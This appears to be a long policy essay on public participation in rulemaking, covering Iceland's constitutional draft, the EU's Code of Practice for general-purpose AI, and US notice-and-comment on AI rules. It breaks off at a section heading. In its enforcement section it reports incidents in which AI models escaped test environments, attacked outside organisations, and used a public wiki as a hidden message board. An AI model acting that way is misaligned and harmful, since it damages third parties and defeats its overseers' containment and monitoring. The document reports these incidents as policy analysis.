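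In July 2013, however, parliament adopted a temporary clause that allowed it to amend the constitution by referendum, with no election in between, and nobody used it to revive the council's draft. This suggests the rule was not the root cause. The parties did not want the draft, and they had no stake in it because the law had kept them off the council. Hudson suggests that the isolation that made the drafters so receptive to the public may also have made ratification less likely. That is hard to prove from one country, but it fits the sequence of events better than the other explanations.

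Fishing companies, which hold quotas entitling them to a share of the catch, had the most obvious reason to oppose the draft. Under the wording filed with Alþingi, the parliament, the state could grant rights to use natural resources only for full payment and for limited periods, and these rights could never become ownership. Hudson names the industry as concerned about this clause but does not document how it lobbied. The best evidence of its influence is indirect. In 2016 officials prepared an amendment on natural resources alone. It kept the ban on permanent ownership but required only a "normal" fee, and only as a general rule. That amendment also failed, which suggests that the resources clause would have met resistance whoever had written it.

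### Constitutional reform in 2026

Iceland has not adopted the council's draft, and its governments now prefer to take up individual issues. ConstitutionNet's *Iceland* records a Council of Europe review of draft amendments in October 2020 and a new set of proposals from the prime minister in June 2024. The coalition that took office that December promised a constitutional clause on nationally owned resources but did not mention the 2011 draft (Government of Iceland, *Stefnuyfirlýsing ríkisstjórnar Samfylkingar, Viðreisnar og Flokks fólksins*, 2024). Sigurbjörnsdóttir and Sæberg's *Þingmálaskrá vetrarins* (2026) lists selected bills from the government's programme for this winter. The clause is not among them, though the full programme is longer.

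Electoral reform, another question put to voters in 2012, is now being pursued through ordinary legislation. According to Iceland Review's *Election Reform Would Create 27 Adjustment Seats* (2026), a Justice Ministry working group proposed in September to keep 63 members of parliament but elect only 36 in fixed constituency seats. The other 27 would hold adjustment seats, which bring each party's share of parliament closer to its share of the vote.

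The 2012 vote on the constitution came up again before the referendum of August 29, 2026, on whether to reopen talks on joining the European Union. The official brochure stated that the government intended to follow the result. In Skessuhorn's *Virðir Alþingi úrslit þjóðaratkvæðagreiðslunnar 29. ágúst?*, Hjartarson argued that this statement was needed only because parliament had ignored the 2012 vote, the only result it had not respected among the five referendums it had called itself. Icelanders voted No. Iceland Review's *What Happens Now After Iceland Rejects EU Talks?* (2026) explains that the vote was advisory and changed no law, but took away the political mandate for talks. The government could easily honour the No vote by leaving the talks closed, but to honour the 2012 vote, parliament would have had to pass a constitution that let 10% of voters force a referendum on its laws.

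## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments on transparency, copyright and safety for companies that develop AI models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those companies. They published three drafts, took comments from about 1,000 registered participants, and released the final text on July 10, 2025. This process is probably the closest anyone has come to drafting safety rules for frontier AI in the open.

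Iceland's council worked largely in isolation from political parties and industry, but the EU's drafters met separately with the regulated companies before finishing a first draft. The companies could also refuse to sign the code.

### What the Code does in law

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but says little about how. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* explains that legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models late, when such models had only just become popular, and left much of the content to later documents. Article 56 therefore tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice.

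A company that does not sign the Code has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which takes more work and has a less certain result. The Act gives a presumption of compliance only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Companies can rely on the Code only until such a standard exists. MediaLaws and another early analysis, *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, therefore go slightly too far when they say that signatories have a presumption of compliance. The Commission can still find a signatory in breach, although it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

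The Commission could also act without the companies' agreement. If no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025, it could write common rules itself. It could also give a code "general validity", a phrase the Act does not define. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* sets out two readings. General validity might bind every provider, much as the German state can extend a wage agreement to a whole industry, or it might only confirm that the code applies throughout the EU. The first reading would have given the Commission strong leverage over companies that refused to sign, but the Commission avoided choosing between the two while the experts were drafting.

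Article 56 gives participants different roles. The AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". The unequal access that critics later attacked therefore has some basis in the law. The phrase "involvement of all interested parties" does not appear in Article 56, although MediaLaws argues that the article calls for it. Under Article 56, the AI Office should aim for codes that take due account of everyone's needs and interests, which officials could do without inviting everyone to the same meetings.

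### A year of drafting

The AI Office opened a consultation on July 30, 2024, and asked organisations and experts who wanted to help with the drafting to sign up by August 25. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The office checked who was eligible, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on September 30, according to the European Commission. They divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and how companies govern them. The 13 experts were the groups' chairs and vice-chairs.

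The chairs wrote the first draft before the working groups had any text to discuss. They based it on the consultation and on a workshop with model providers, as the European Commission acknowledged when it published the draft. After that, the chairs revised each version after it went out for comment.

| Version | Published | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | Two weeks |
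| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | Until January 15, 2025 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | Until March 30, 2025 |
| Final text | July 10, 2025 | None |

The comment period on the second draft ran over Christmas. The third draft was due in mid-February, but the chairs took another three weeks to work in the feedback and make the text legally robust. The final text missed the Act's deadline of May 2 by ten weeks.

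The last gap between versions was the longest, with no new text made public for four months. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused after heavy criticism of the third draft, and that consultations with providers took place before the final text appeared. Participants who sent comments in March learned how their comments had been handled only when it was too late to reply.

The Code is therefore only partly an example of open drafting. Anyone could read the three drafts, but the working groups were open only to people who had signed up by August 25, 2024, eleven weeks before the first draft appeared. In Brazil, by contrast, anyone who came across the draft Marco Civil could register a username and comment the same day.

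### Who could speak, write or meet the chairs

Each working group had about 300 members, and the organisers chose ten in advance to speak at each meeting. Everyone else could answer online polls, type questions into a form, or fill in a questionnaire afterwards. Polls covered only the questions their writers thought to ask, so written comments were the main way to raise something new. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft. Even if each came from a different participant, almost two-thirds of the plenary sent nothing.

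Model providers could do all of this and also met the chairs in separate workshops, one before the first draft and more after the later ones. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The European Commission promised high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary. Other participants could therefore learn roughly what providers wanted, but not which company had asked for what.

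Governments also had a separate channel. The chairs presented the first draft to national experts on the AI Board, an advisory body of the 27 member states, and reported to a working group of the European Parliament in December 2024.

After the third draft, the chairs planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build products on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). MediaLaws writes that civil society was never invited to such a workshop. Either the planned civil society workshops were not held or MediaLaws overlooked them. Even if civil society was invited in spring 2025, that was about half a year after the providers' first invitation.

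### Safety rules from draft to draft

The list of systemic risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six in the first draft to four in the final text. The first draft listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final text leaves out automated research and discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination had already moved to a separate list of risks that companies only had to consider. Companies must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves whether each one is systemic.

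Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected to the change on discrimination. The change is defensible, since other parts of the AI Act cover discrimination by systems that sort job applicants or assess credit. But how seriously to treat mass discrimination is a value judgement, so the opinions of 1,000 people should have counted for more than the expertise of 13.

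Companies got less of what they wanted on outside evaluation. Providers generally preferred to assess their own models, and industry argued that the Code should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted compulsory assessment by outsiders. The third draft devoted a commitment to independent assessors. The final text moved the subject to an appendix but kept the duty. A company must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or unless it has searched for evaluators and found none. The first exception could cover many models, because the company makes the comparison itself.

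The final rule on securing model weights requires nearly the same protection as the third draft, but no longer ties it to an outside standard. The third draft told companies to meet at least the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. Security at that level should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but not the best-funded state hackers. The final text drops the RAND level and lets each company define its own security goal, as long as the goal covers insiders and outside attackers other than states.

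The second draft also contained preliminary examples of key performance indicators, which are measurable signs that a company is keeping a commitment, but the final text has none. The Commission found this acceptable in its assessment of August 1, 2025, because the rules were new and the companies varied so much in capacity. It encouraged signatories to develop indicators later. Article 56 calls for them only "as appropriate".

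The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final text has ten, partly because some duties, such as outside evaluation, moved into another commitment or an appendix rather than being dropped.

Most of these changes suited the companies, but it is hard to trace any of them to a particular submission. The Commission said that the improvements in the third draft came from feedback on the second, but did not say whose. Hudson could match Icelanders' proposals with changes in the constitution because each proposal was on a public website. The published drafts and summary minutes alone do not allow the same comparison for the Code, so it is unclear how much of the feedback was adopted.

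The chairs' own views also affected the text. In December 2024 they said they were trying to make the commitments proportionate, for example to the size of the provider. That aim may have led them to loosen some of the commitments even without lobbying.

### The dispute over capture

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving model providers privileged access through the dedicated workshops. They also alleged that consultants the Commission had hired to help with the process had conflicts of interest because of commercial ties to the industry. The Commission's notices confirm that the workshops took place. The allegation about the consultants is more serious if true, since people who organise meetings and summarise comments can influence what the drafters read.

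Ten days before the final text appeared, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a think tank that favours strict enforcement, so they had good contacts and a clear position. They give no source for the claim about access. If it is right, the regulated companies could react to a text that the other participants could not see.

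Nemitz and Oueslati's explanation is more persuasive than their evidence. The Code is voluntary, so people in Brussels came to judge it by how many large companies would sign. A company could therefore push for a weaker text by threatening not to sign. The Trump administration's hostility to European digital rules made the threat more credible, and the Commission was trying to appear friendly to innovation. Nemitz and Oueslati advised the Commission to treat the threat as a bluff and adopt the Code without the companies' signatures, perhaps in a stricter version. They point out that Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

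Google made the opposite complaint, that developers were outnumbered. They certainly were, since the safety chapter covers only a few companies and the plenary had 1,000 participants. But the plenary didn't vote on the text, so the numbers mattered little. A company with one engineer in a small workshop with the chairs was probably better placed to influence the text than 50 charities filling in a questionnaire.

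Other critics objected more to the conditions for everyone else than to the companies' access. MediaLaws argues that the tight schedule favoured organisations with staff to spare and shut out people who could not spend whole working days on the drafts. The technical demands had the same effect. Participants had less than three weeks to read the third draft's 18 commitments, work out how a measure on model evaluation, for example, would operate, and write useful feedback. Large developers already employ people with this knowledge. Despite their criticism, Nemitz and Oueslati called the breadth of the process one of the Code's core innovations.

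MediaLaws makes two weaker objections. The first is that participants had no part in writing the text, but that was also true of the Marco Civil's main consultation and of Iceland's constitution. The second is that some chairs came from outside the EU, but few people have enough expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the Commission still had to approve the result.

The Commission relied on the minutes to show that the provider workshops were transparent, and the chairs offered extra workshops to the groups that had been left out. When the Commission assessed the Code in August 2025, it concluded that the text took due account of the people affected. Its reasons concerned the content, such as lighter documentation duties for small providers, rather than how the experts had written it. MediaLaws fairly complains that this does not address the argument about procedure.

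The evidence only partly supports the claim that the companies captured the process. They had better access than anyone else, and the text moved towards their positions on the list of risks, the security benchmark and the performance indicators. But it kept outside evaluation, incident reporting and the companies' duty to give the AI Office their safety frameworks. A process run purely for their benefit would probably have dropped at least outside evaluation.

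### The standards bodies

If a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is ever published, it will replace the Code as the recognised way to comply, so it matters how Europe writes its AI standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for other parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules on high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or policing. Their joint committee, JTC21, works through national delegations, and experts typically pay a national standards body to join one.

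Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) identified 143 people who said online that they belonged to the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%. The sample omits members who do not mention their work online, and they may differ from those who do. More than half of the corporate members came from European companies, so the committee did not simply serve American companies, but multinationals could join through several countries at once. One anonymous expert described people from seven delegations who agreed with each other and turned out to "have the same line manager".

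The committee publishes no list of members, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attends. Most standards bodies also sell their finished standards rather than publish them for free. The Commission replied that industry's majority was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society had more experts here than in other areas of product safety. The committee's chair, however, published an unusual amount about work in progress.

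The Code was drafted much more openly than standards are. Its text was free to read at each stage, its authors were named and came from outside the companies, and the process produced at least summary minutes. People who think the working groups were too closed still have a strong reason to want the Code to survive, since the alternative in the Act is a standard.

### Dangerous information

The Commission's notices and the critics' accounts mention no case in which dangerous information leaked during the drafting. This is weak evidence, because none of these sources was written to investigate the question. But the Code's design made such a leak unlikely. It describes types of test but contains no test questions, so participants could debate whether outsiders should test a model for help with biological weapons without saying what the testers would ask. Companies provide the sensitive details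 later, in their reports to the AI Office, and may leave some of them out of the summaries they publish.

Companies would set their own limits on biological weapons later, so no one in the working groups could say whether a particular company's limit was too lenient.

### Who signed

The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

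Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the text was finished, that it would not sign the Code. In July it said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Nemitz and Oueslati took the early announcement as proof that the refusal had little to do with the content. The announcement at least shows that the chairs could not have won Meta over with better wording.

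The other companies' signatures are harder to interpret. Lobbying may have made the Code easy to comply with, or companies that want to sell in Europe may find signing easier than inventing and defending their own method of compliance. Both are probably partly true.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a false or incomplete answer to a request for information can also lead to a fine.

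The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have signed the Code by then or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site that published Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that she wanted to know how the most advanced developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The first two questions concern the rules on weights and outside evaluation that had gone through the drafts.

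Before the Code was finished, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned that some companies might refuse to sign because they expected inspectors to start with signatories. The early requests do not support that expectation, since they went mainly to companies with which the AI Office had no informal contact. Virkkunen said she had left some providers out because the office was already in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

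Two incidents in summer 2026 were a harder test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for further details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

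OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's reporting deadlines, if they applied to this kind of incident. Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

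It is less clear whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups argued that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Collecting more comments on a draft would not give the EU that capacity.

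By early December the Commission had fined nobody over the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks, but several lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. The working groups could not have settled this question, because a code can spell out the duties in the Act but cannot extend them to activities that the Act exempts.

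## Public comments on US AI rules

A US agency that wants to issue a binding rule must usually let anyone comment on the proposal, under the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, decided who could join its working groups. Several studies from 2026 examine what the comments submitted to US agencies contain and what happens to them, and one covers only comments on AI.

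### From a proposal to a rule

Congress often passes a broad statute and leaves the details to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. People then have a set period, often 30 to 60 days, to send comments, usually through regulations.gov. The agency's staff read them and decide whether to keep, change or drop each part of the proposal. When the agency publishes the final rule, it must respond to the significant comments, roughly those raising a point that could affect the decision.

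Anyone the rule harms can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. The agency must respond to such objections, but it can still reject them. Courts long treated this duty as part of their review of whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself (Levin, 2025). Participants in Finland's traffic law and in vTaiwan had no similar right to a response.

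Harvard EELP's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the exceptions to notice and comment as narrow, but agencies have been stretching them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared in March 2025 that efforts to control the border and immigration fell under the foreign affairs exception. An administration could presumably say the same of some AI rules.

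Before proposing a rule, an agency may issue a request for information, which asks questions without offering draft text. The agency need not answer the replies or write a rule afterwards. In April 2026, for example, ACUS (2026), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked how officials should decide applications for benefits, loans and licences. A reply can influence an agency before it commits to an approach, but the sender cannot later challenge the agency in court for ignoring it. Agencies also take comments on non-binding documents, such as draft guidelines on AI misuse. Bills in Congress do not go through notice and comment.

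### What commenters cite on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence that people send to federal agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "frontier model", got 208 results, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket holds an agency's notice and the comments on it. Each one they kept was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Both requests for information and proposed rules qualified.

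The researchers analysed 2,664 of the 13,698 comments in the 40 dockets. They dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggests that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these short comments, and most of the rest were form letters. The researchers also removed near-identical letters, spreadsheets, images and supplementary attachments. In one near-identical pair, an artist and the owner of a small animation business complained that AI companies had trained models on their work without consent or payment.

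That is a sensible way to study citations, but it leaves out most of the people who commented. The animators' letter contains no evidence an engineer could use, but it clearly records what some people think is fair, and any AI rule is partly a judgement about fairness.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the evidence cited in the comments, with separate prompts for links, footnotes and reference lists. On 101 documents they had marked by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and about four-fifths of what it returned was correct. The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into websites, research articles, government documents and legal sources. More than half were websites.

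The table gives each group's citation rate as a multiple of the rate for businesses, estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for comment length. A typical business comment had about four citations, and a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
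|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made more than half of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues expected businesses to stand out for self-citation, as food companies had in earlier research on public health, but they did not. The researchers write at one point in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but by their own figures, 40% of the research papers universities cited were their own, against 16% for businesses. However, 64% of the research businesses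 cited from their own staff had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

### Evidence of capture

Legal scholar Wendy Wagner's 2010 theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm an agency with technical material. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited every kind of source less than any group except individuals did, and concluded there was little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture.

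The conclusion is reasonable, but a citation count is a weak test of the theory because a company that controls the facts has little need to cite anyone. If a developer writes that a proposed security measure would delay a model by six months, it may cite nothing, and no outsider can check the figure. The business category also covers companies of every kind, so the few developers of frontier models could behave differently from the average. Trade associations, which often speak for those same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

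The study also cannot show whether any of the cited evidence influenced policy. The researchers did not look at how commenters used their citations, and many of the dockets never led to a regulation that could be compared with the comments. They acknowledge these limits and add that the AI industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information capture using a far larger collection, 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. When they sorted claims by type of argument, 63% of industry's claims were about economic costs, which agencies must weigh for major rules, and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal questions, which agencies must answer or risk losing in court. Individuals spread their claims over many subjects. Spangher and colleagues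 say that this confirms Wagner's theory. It does confirm that professionals know which arguments an agency has to address, which is a real advantage, but it does not show that they got rules the public would have rejected.

Lack of public participation may be a larger problem. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, write that industry dominates most rulemakings and that in many of them no citizens or public interest groups take part. AI attracts more attention than most subjects, but a technical amendment to an AI rule might not.

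### Whether comments change rules

The best-known finding on influence is from Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, who reported in 2006 that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias. If both the Yackees and Tran and colleagues are right, companies' influence does not depend on citing more sources. It may come from the economic and legal arguments that Spangher and colleagues counted, or from contact with officials before the proposal appears. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research showing that organised groups have extensive influence at that earlier stage. They also say organised groups send massive comments that seem designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

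Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

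Spangher and colleagues' figures seem more encouraging. When an agency changed a provision, it took wording into the rule from 11% of the comments matched to that provision. When it added a provision, the share was 26%. But these shares cover only provisions that the agency changed or added, so they don't measure a comment's overall chance of success. A language model also judged which comments had been used, and people who checked 51 of its findings of direct uptake agreed with about 80% of them.

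A match between a comment and a change can also be a coincidence, as with Hudson's list of successful proposals in Iceland. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) followed 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and thresholds, through 29 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. Most of the revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. Within any one rulemaking, the link between comments and revision was too weak to distinguish from chance.

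They also found no clear difference between obligations that commenters opposed and those they supported. That fits the law, which requires agencies to weigh arguments but not to count votes. The quality of a comment seems to matter even when the commenter is powerful. Kinnard (2026) found in *Why Comment?* that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to better comments from members of Congress than to comments from committee chairs or the majority party.

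In Fan and Yao's view, the inequality therefore arises mostly before an agency reads any comments, because only some people have the time and training to find the obligations that affect them.

### What lay people can add

Regulation Room, the Cornell project that vTaiwan's volunteers took as their model, began in 2009 and tried to reduce that inequality. Its team posted short, plain-language explanations online of proposed federal rules, including ones on texting by truck drivers and the rights of airline passengers. Moderators, many of them law students, asked people for details and reasons, pointed them to the relevant part of the proposal and encouraged them to answer each other. The team then wrote a summary of the discussion and sent it to the agency as a comment.

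Participants mostly contributed what Cynthia Farina, the law professor who led the project, and her colleagues called "situated knowledge", similar to the local knowledge behind the best contributions to Finland's traffic experiment. A truck driver, for example, can say which messages dispatchers expect drivers to answer on the road, or where a definition doesn't match the equipment in the cab. This knowledge seldom looks like a lawyer's comment, so officials can easily miss it if nobody asks follow-up questions.

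Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* objects to the whole effort to make citizens' comments more like lobbyists' comments. It argues that most comments belong to organised campaigns and work more like petitions, so researchers should treat them as part of the campaigns' lobbying. This describes well how most people take part, but an agency cannot learn from a petition that a definition is unclear.

In a small study, *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) examined whether lay people can do that for AI. Their website, also called AI-Voyager, lets people read AI laws and ask questions of a chatbot that cites passages from the text. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 24 who knew almost nothing about two state bills: a New York bill, since enacted, on software that public bodies use in hiring, and a North Carolina proposal to license chatbots that handle health information. For each bill,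 participants read for three minutes, explored the text with the chatbot for nine, and then answered questions aloud with the chatbot hidden.

When the researchers asked what they would change or clarify, few participants objected to a bill's aims, and most asked how its provisions would apply. One noticed that the chatbot bill created licences without explaining how the state would grant them. Another asked what would happen to other data after a 60-day retention period. Several wanted to know who would enforce the hiring law or which employers it covered, and one asked whether "AI" in it meant machine learning or ChatGPT.

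A drafter would want to hear these questions, but the experiment can't show that beginners would think of them without help. Every participant used the chatbot, and the question about the 60 days began with a follow-up the chatbot had suggested. Participants also tended to trust its citations rather than check them, and no legislator saw the results.

Still, agencies are relatively willing to act on requests for clarification. In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University studied rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when the comment only asked for clearer language, and rarely when it attacked the rule's legal basis. Lay readers may therefore be best at the kind of comment most likely to succeed, though the resulting change is usually small. Without knowing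 how to test a model, they could ask when a 15-day reporting period in a frontier AI rule begins, or whether a near miss counts as an incident.

### Fake comments and inflated counts

The most comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on network neutrality, the principle that Brazil had put into the Marco Civil. The FCC received about 25 million comments. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million against it. The FCC repealed the rules. Its final decision cited individual filings by number, and a researcher used those citations to recover about 1,200 links between comments and responses.

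Fake comments on that scale did not require modern AI, and neither did the most suspicious comment totals of 2025 and 2026. Until September 2026, regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and added their answer to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a land management docket, whose total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. A technical order for one Airbus model, which closed for comment in November 2025, shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Reporters wrote that 500,000 people had commented on new rules for federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The site's operator has since removed the question but has not corrected the old totals.

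Some large surges of comments are also genuine. Tech Policy Press analysed about 51,000 of the comments on the grants rule and found that only 16% were form letters. About 94% of the comments opposed the rule, and almost all the support was organised.

There is no well-documented case of AI-written comments being submitted to a federal docket on the scale of 2017, but they would be harder to spot than earlier mass comments. Agencies look mainly for repeated text. The EPA, for example, posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, and it posted only 2,095 of the 121,798 comments it received on a 2026 water rule. A language model can word every letter differently, so looking for repeated text would miss a campaign that used one.

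Spangher and colleagues asked AI models to comment on 558 real proposals. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a point that a human commenter had made. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people. Most models' comments agreed more with those of government and industry than with those of labour unions, and asking the models to adopt a union's point of view did not close the gap. These results may not apply to current models, which are well ahead of GPT-5, the newest one tested, or to determined campaigners, who would give more specific instructions. But many people who simply ask a chatbot for help might send milder comments than they would have written themselves.

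By law, a flood of comments should make little difference to the outcome. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. But comments take staff time to process, and the number on regulations.gov rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5 million a year in 2016–2025. A flood of detailed, technical comments would be worse than a flood of form letters, because the agency has to answer each significant point, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A company used to have to pay for analysis if it wanted to submit more than a charity could answer. Now both can produce it cheaply, and the agency has to read it all.

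### AI as the reader

At least seven federal agencies use AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and sentiment. These uses carry a legal risk because an agency has to explain its reasoning, and nobody can fully explain how most AI systems reach their conclusions.

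Sorting comments by sentiment is also of limited use, since the law is concerned with arguments and Fan and Yao found no clear difference between the effects of support and opposition. A tool would be more useful if it found the one comment in 100,000 that raises a new point, but if it missed that comment, a court could strike down the rule. Errors are likely. Spangher and colleagues tried to include every comment they collected but could extract usable text from only about 71%, partly because some files were unreadable.

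Corcoran (2023) lists four purposes of notice and comment: accuracy, accountability to the courts, democratic legitimacy and "the right to be taken seriously". AI could easily improve accuracy while weakening that right, because a person who describes an injury to an agency probably expects a human to read about it. Caputo is more hopeful, and argues that courts and the public could also use AI to check an agency's reasoning. He would require agencies to keep a file on every AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, how they tested it and which version they ran.

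Agencies have no common standard yet for processing comments. *ACUS Update* (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that ACUS began looking for consultants in April 2026 to study how agencies do this. On October 26, ACUS published a request for comments on the subject.

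## Who drafted the US frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026

Bills do not go through notice and comment, so the people who write them decide who sees them and when. Frontier AI rules in the United States have come from four kinds of drafter. California's governor asked academics for a report, which became the basis of a state law. Two members of Congress published a draft bill and asked for reactions. Anthropic wrote a bill and gave it to lawmakers in confidence. The White House negotiated commitments with companies in private.

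### California's report and SB 53

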